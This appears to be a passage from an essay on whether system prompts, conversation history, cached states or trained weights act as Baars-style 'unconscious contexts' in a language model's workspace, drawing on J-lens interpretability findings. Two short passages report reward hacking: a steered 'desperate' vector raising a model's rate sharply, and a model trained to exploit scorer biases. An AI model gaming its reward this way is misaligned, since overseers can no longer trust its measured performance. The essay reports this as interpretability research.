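The opposite argument starts from how little of a prompt can be in the workspace at once. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the readout at any point, and a long prompt contains thousands. Attention gives almost every stored entry some weight, so most of the material that goes into a word must be outside the workspace when the model writes it. The spelling instruction is a plausible example, since it probably doesn't need to be in the workspace at each word, just as a British writer doesn't need to think about British spelling at each word.

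This argument is also a reconstruction, but Schwitzgebel describes a human case that fits it. A speaker's goal of impressing colleagues can affect a whole talk without being part of the speaker's moment-to-moment experience. Schwitzgebel presents this as a possible problem for workspace theory, because the goal seems to reach many processes without being conscious. Baars would more naturally call the goal an unconscious context, since the theory includes unconscious goals that guide what people think and do. A system prompt resembles such a goal because it is in place before the conversation starts, it bears on every sentence, and there is rarely a reason for the model to mention it.

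However, Baars's unconscious contexts shape what is conscious, so part of a prompt must do more than influence a word to count as one. A spelling instruction might affect the output by a route that bypasses the workspace, as the line count did when Claude broke lines. Attention weight is also a very weak standard, because if any weight sufficed, the 30-day rule would be an unconscious context for every comma in the reply. The argument therefore covers only the parts of a prompt that measurably change what the workspace holds, which may be a small share.

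### Input or memory

A prompt could also be like a page of notes. What the model retrieves from it becomes content, but the page itself is neither content nor an unconscious context. Gurnee and colleagues make most of this argument in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they point out that the workspace doesn't have to hold what attention can retrieve. They don't ask whether a prompt is an unconscious context, but they clearly treat the store that attention retrieves from as separate from the workspace.

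People have something similar, which Dehaene, Naccache and three colleagues called "preconscious" information in a 2006 taxonomy. It is strong enough to enter the workspace but stays out because the person is attending to something else.

In the commentary that Anthropic invited, Nanda describes how such retrieval works for facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up facts about Jordan as soon as it processes the surname. These include basketball and Chicago, although nothing yet indicates which will matter. A later position then retrieves the sport. "Chicago" remains stored and could have been retrieved if the sentence had been about a city instead.

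The comparison with notes fails in one respect. Notes have no effect on someone who isn't looking at them, but both instructions have already affected the vectors for "kettle" by the time the shop's chatbot starts its reply. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger case from research by Beckmann and Butlin. A model maintains its persona, the character it presents, by attending to its own earlier activations, whereas notes don't normally maintain their reader's personality. When researchers edited the stored activations, the model's description of itself changed.

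### A role that changes

Baars's footnote about the moon crater suggests that being an unconscious context may be a relation, in which case the same sentence can be content for one computation and an unconscious context for another. Gurnee and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that whether a piece of information is in the J-space depends on what the model needs to do with it. They don't apply this conclusion to prompts as such, but it could easily be extended to them.

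Huang and Wang found much the same with photographs, where the question determined which object's name became readable. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model stores the name and traits of the person under discussion in one format and those of people it read about earlier in another. The model can answer explicit questions only from the first format, so the same fact can be present in two forms when the model can report only one of them.

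Researchers could test this view on the shop's chatbot with the J-lens. If the view is right, the 30-day rule should be in the workspace while the model works out whether the kettle qualifies. While the model writes "apologise", the spelling instruction should affect the word from outside the workspace. If the customer then asks about the "s", the spelling instruction should enter the workspace and the 30-day rule should leave it.

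A drawback of this view is that a prompt can be classified as context or content only relative to the word the model is writing. The view also fits awkwardly with Baars's expectation that an unconscious context is stable, since a prompt can gain and lose that status within a sentence. Its readiness to serve as context could be stable, however.

### Two meanings of attention

The fact that a model attends to its prompt does not show that the prompt is content, because attention in transformers differs from attention in people. People are usually conscious of what they attend to, and in Baars's theory, attention controls what enters the workspace. Transformer attention retrieves stored vectors throughout the model. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer performs 5,120 separate retrievals for every token, many of them in the early layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise.

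Dehaene and Naccache mention a well-known finding that people who are busy with one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Light from the gorilla reaches their eyes, but they aren't aware of it. An attention head is more like the eyes than like the viewer's attention, because it makes an entry's information available for processing, and something else determines whether that information reaches the workspace.

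The few heads that relay J-space vectors between positions look like better counterparts to attention in Baars's sense. Switching them off prevented most reports of an injected thought. But they mainly pass on what is already in the J-space rather than selecting what enters it. The line-count experiments suggest that some kind of selection takes place, but its mechanism is still unknown.

Chandaria and colleagues add that transformer attention involves no real competition for a limited resource, because the model calculates the relevance of all tokens in parallel. This is a fair description of the heads taken together, although the weights within each head must sum to one. Chandaria and colleagues also accept that the J-space findings complicate their conclusion, since a limited workspace can apparently form without a separate mechanism that forces a choice.

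Evidence that a model attends to its system prompt shows only that the prompt can affect the next word, which is already part of all four views.

### Available or accessed now

The argument that a prompt is content assumes that whatever is available to the model is in its workspace. A model can also say on request that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody would claim this fact is in its workspace while it writes about a kettle. If availability were enough, the workspace would contain nearly everything the model knows and have no meaningful limit on its capacity.

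Schwitzgebel describes a related mistake called the refrigerator light illusion. Someone who opens the door to check the light will always find it on, because opening the door switches it on. Similarly, people who ask themselves whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes may produce the feeling by checking. Asking a chatbot whether it is aware of its spelling instruction could likewise make it aware of the instruction. The opposite mistake is also possible, because you may have felt your shoes two minutes ago even if you can't remember it, and an instruction may have been in a model's workspace even if the model fails to mention it.

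People can't check whether they are conscious of something without turning their attention to it. The J-lens comes close to allowing such a check in a language model, because researchers can use it to read the workspace while the model writes "apologise", without asking the model anything. The lens can miss concepts that have no token of their own.

Availability also doesn't guarantee that a model will select the right information. Huang and Wang followed a model through the training that connects its image processing to its language processing. The names of objects in a picture became readable early on, but the model learned only later to reliably bring up the object a question was about.

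Workspace theorists disagree about whether access comes in degrees. As Schwitzgebel explains, Dehaene holds that a representation either enters the workspace completely or stays out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares consciousness to fame, so a representation can influence some processes without reaching others. On Dennett's account, the 30-day rule might influence many processes and the spelling instruction only a few, and there would be no sharp line between content and unconscious context. The sudden switch between two countries in the ignition test favours Dehaene's view, but that test blended two words at a single position, so it doesn't show how whole instructions gain access.

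### One forward pass or a stream

A forward pass is one run through a model's layers, and a model produces one token per pass as it writes. If a single pass is the right unit for identifying content, then content is only what the workspace layers hold for the current token. Suppose "30" is in the workspace while the model writes "too" but not while it writes "late". If an attention head still retrieves it for "late", then something that was content one token ago now affects the computation from outside the workspace. Nearly all of the prompt is also outside the workspace during any one pass. If the right unit is a stream of many tokens, the 30-day rule could count as content throughout the sentence, much as people stay aware of what they are talking about.

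Butlin and colleagues leave open whether each forward pass might be conscious separately or a whole conversation might form one stream of experience. The same choice between a single pass and a whole conversation arises for access, whether or not the model has any experience.

Chandaria and colleagues give a reason to prefer the single pass. They write that a transformer "resets completely between forward passes", leaving no integrated state except the text, and they describe the J-space as a workspace within one pass. "Completely" seems too strong, because the key-value cache carries intermediate results from earlier passes into later ones.

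There is also direct evidence that workspace content carries over. Gurnee and colleagues found that the top word in the readout stays the same across neighbouring tokens more often than chance would predict in the workspace layers, but barely does so in the early layers. Content can also steer a sentence towards a later word. When Claude was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, "fight" was in the readout from the start of the line. Replacing it with "light" changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning".

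The model's own output provides another link. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a model that keeps producing text has a loop connecting its current J-space to past and future output. This loop is a much narrower channel than the cache. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), whereas the vector behind it contains thousands of numbers.

The choice of unit also affects whether the prompt comes from outside it. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several things that a user might be talking to, including the model itself and a "thread", which is tied to the memory of a single conversation. A system prompt is part of a thread's identity, whereas a single forward pass receives the same prompt as input.

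So far, the evidence best fits a small workspace at each token, with some of its content carrying over to the next. If this is right, the 30-day rule could be content for several words in a row, but probably not for a whole conversation.

### Can workspace content be a "context"?

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space's content may be a single "state of mind" or "context" in Baars's sense. Taken literally, this contradicts his definition, under which such contexts are unconscious. They were most likely using "context" loosely, since they were estimating how much the J-space holds, and "state of mind" would have been enough for that purpose.

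The contents of the workspace at one moment can also frame how the model handles other information. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words such as "fake" and "dangerous" in the J-space might act as tags that affect how the model interprets its other representations. Chandaria and colleagues similarly compare emotion vectors, which are internal directions linked to emotions such as desperation, to a "globally broadcast contextual signal". In one experiment they cite, strengthening the "desperate" vector raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking from about 5% to 70%. If such signals are in the workspace, they are content that influences processing much as an unconscious context would.

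Even so, the J-space doesn't fit Baars's term well. Unconscious contexts resist change, but a single colour word cleared most of the animals from Claude's readout. The J-space also probably doesn't always hold just one state of mind. Claude could think about two concepts at the same token when told to, although it struggled to do multi-step arithmetic in its J-space while representing another concept. It seems better to say that some content frames other content, and to reserve "unconscious context" for whatever frames content from outside.

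### The trained weights as a rival candidate

A model's weights may be a better candidate for an unconscious context than anything in its prompt. They affect every word, they last from one conversation to the next, and the model can't quote them. The most relevant evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same model after further training (post-training) had taught it to act as the Assistant.

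The researchers gave both models a message from a user whose pain had gone after a dose of Tylenol, either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. They read the J-space at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", well before the Assistant's turn.

| Words in the readout | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| Post-trained model | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

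The two models give similar replies in such cases, but the base model tends not to represent the reaction until the Assistant's turn. The researchers found the same pattern in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was still processing the message. The researchers describe the Assistant's perspective as having become the "default frame" from which the J-space evaluates a conversation. Butlin and colleagues similarly say that the accessible representations in the base model take different points of view at different times, and that post-training draws them towards one that persists.

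This experiment is more useful for studying unconscious contexts than most prompt experiments. Both models receive the same message, so the difference in the workspace must come from the weights. The user's message contains no instruction to look out for overdoses.

The frame also seems to persist when a system prompt assigns a different role. When a prompt gave Claude a character to play, "disclaimer" appeared in the post-trained model's readout but not in the base model's. The post-trained model apparently still assessed the role from the Assistant's point of view.

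The evidence is limited to a few small sets of messages. The weights also store grammar, geography and arithmetic in the same numbers, so calling all of them an unconscious context is a bit like calling a person's entire brain one. The Assistant's point of view is a more precise candidate. Chandaria and colleagues cite research in which the default assistant character corresponds to a stable region of a model's activations, so it may be possible to locate this point of view. The candidate would then be an active representation that the weights produce, and researchers could test how much of it lies in the J-space.

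Some of what training produces is content. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on neutral questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, but never in a comparison model's. The readout at the start of its reply also contained words such as "AI" and "assistant". A model can therefore have access to part of the frame, such as the fact that it is an assistant, without having access to the fact that this role led it to treat a dose as dangerous.

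Weights also don't change the way Baars's unconscious contexts do. A surprise can break up an unconscious context, and a rival context can displace it. A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, which Dehaene and Naccache count among the main differences between models and people. A model that misreads "The ship sailed past the harbor sank" can correct itself by the end of the sentence, but it will be just as likely to misread the sentence in the next conversation.

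### The candidates against Baars's tests

The view that a sentence's role can change fits the evidence best of the four. It explains why a line count enters the workspace for one question and not for another, without treating everything a model could retrieve as content. It also means that a score can only describe how a candidate usually behaves. The table applies Baars's requirements that an unconscious context must shape the workspace's contents, persist, and stay outside the workspace while it acts.

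| Candidate | Shapes the workspace? | Persists? | Stays outside while it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes. Assigning a character brings "disclaimer" into the readout. | Partly. The text stays, but LLaMA2 followed it less within eight rounds. | Sometimes. The model can quote it, but needn't have it in the workspace to follow it. |
| Conversation history | Yes. A few animals fill the readout with the names of others. | Partly. The text stays, but a new topic soon clears the old one from the readout. | Sometimes. Recent words are in the readout, while older unrelated ones drop out. |
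| Rules extracted from examples | Probably. They change the answer, but their effect on the J-space is untested. | Poorly. The active form appears only when an answer is due. | Unclear. The rule for opposites decoded to related words, and the one for French to nonsense. |
| Cached states of a text | Yes, when a head reads them. They carried an injected concept forward to a report. | Yes. Later text never changes them. | Partly. Most of what they hold has no verbal label, but retrieval can turn some of it into content. |
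| Trained prefixes with no text behind them | Untested. They steer the output, but researchers measured only the quality of the text. | Yes. The same prefix works for every input. | Untested. They contain no sentence to quote, but the model might still be able to describe the task. |
| Weights | Yes. Post-training brings "dangerous" into the readout for the same message. | Yes. They are the same in every conversation. | Mostly. The model can't quote them, but some of what they produce is content. |
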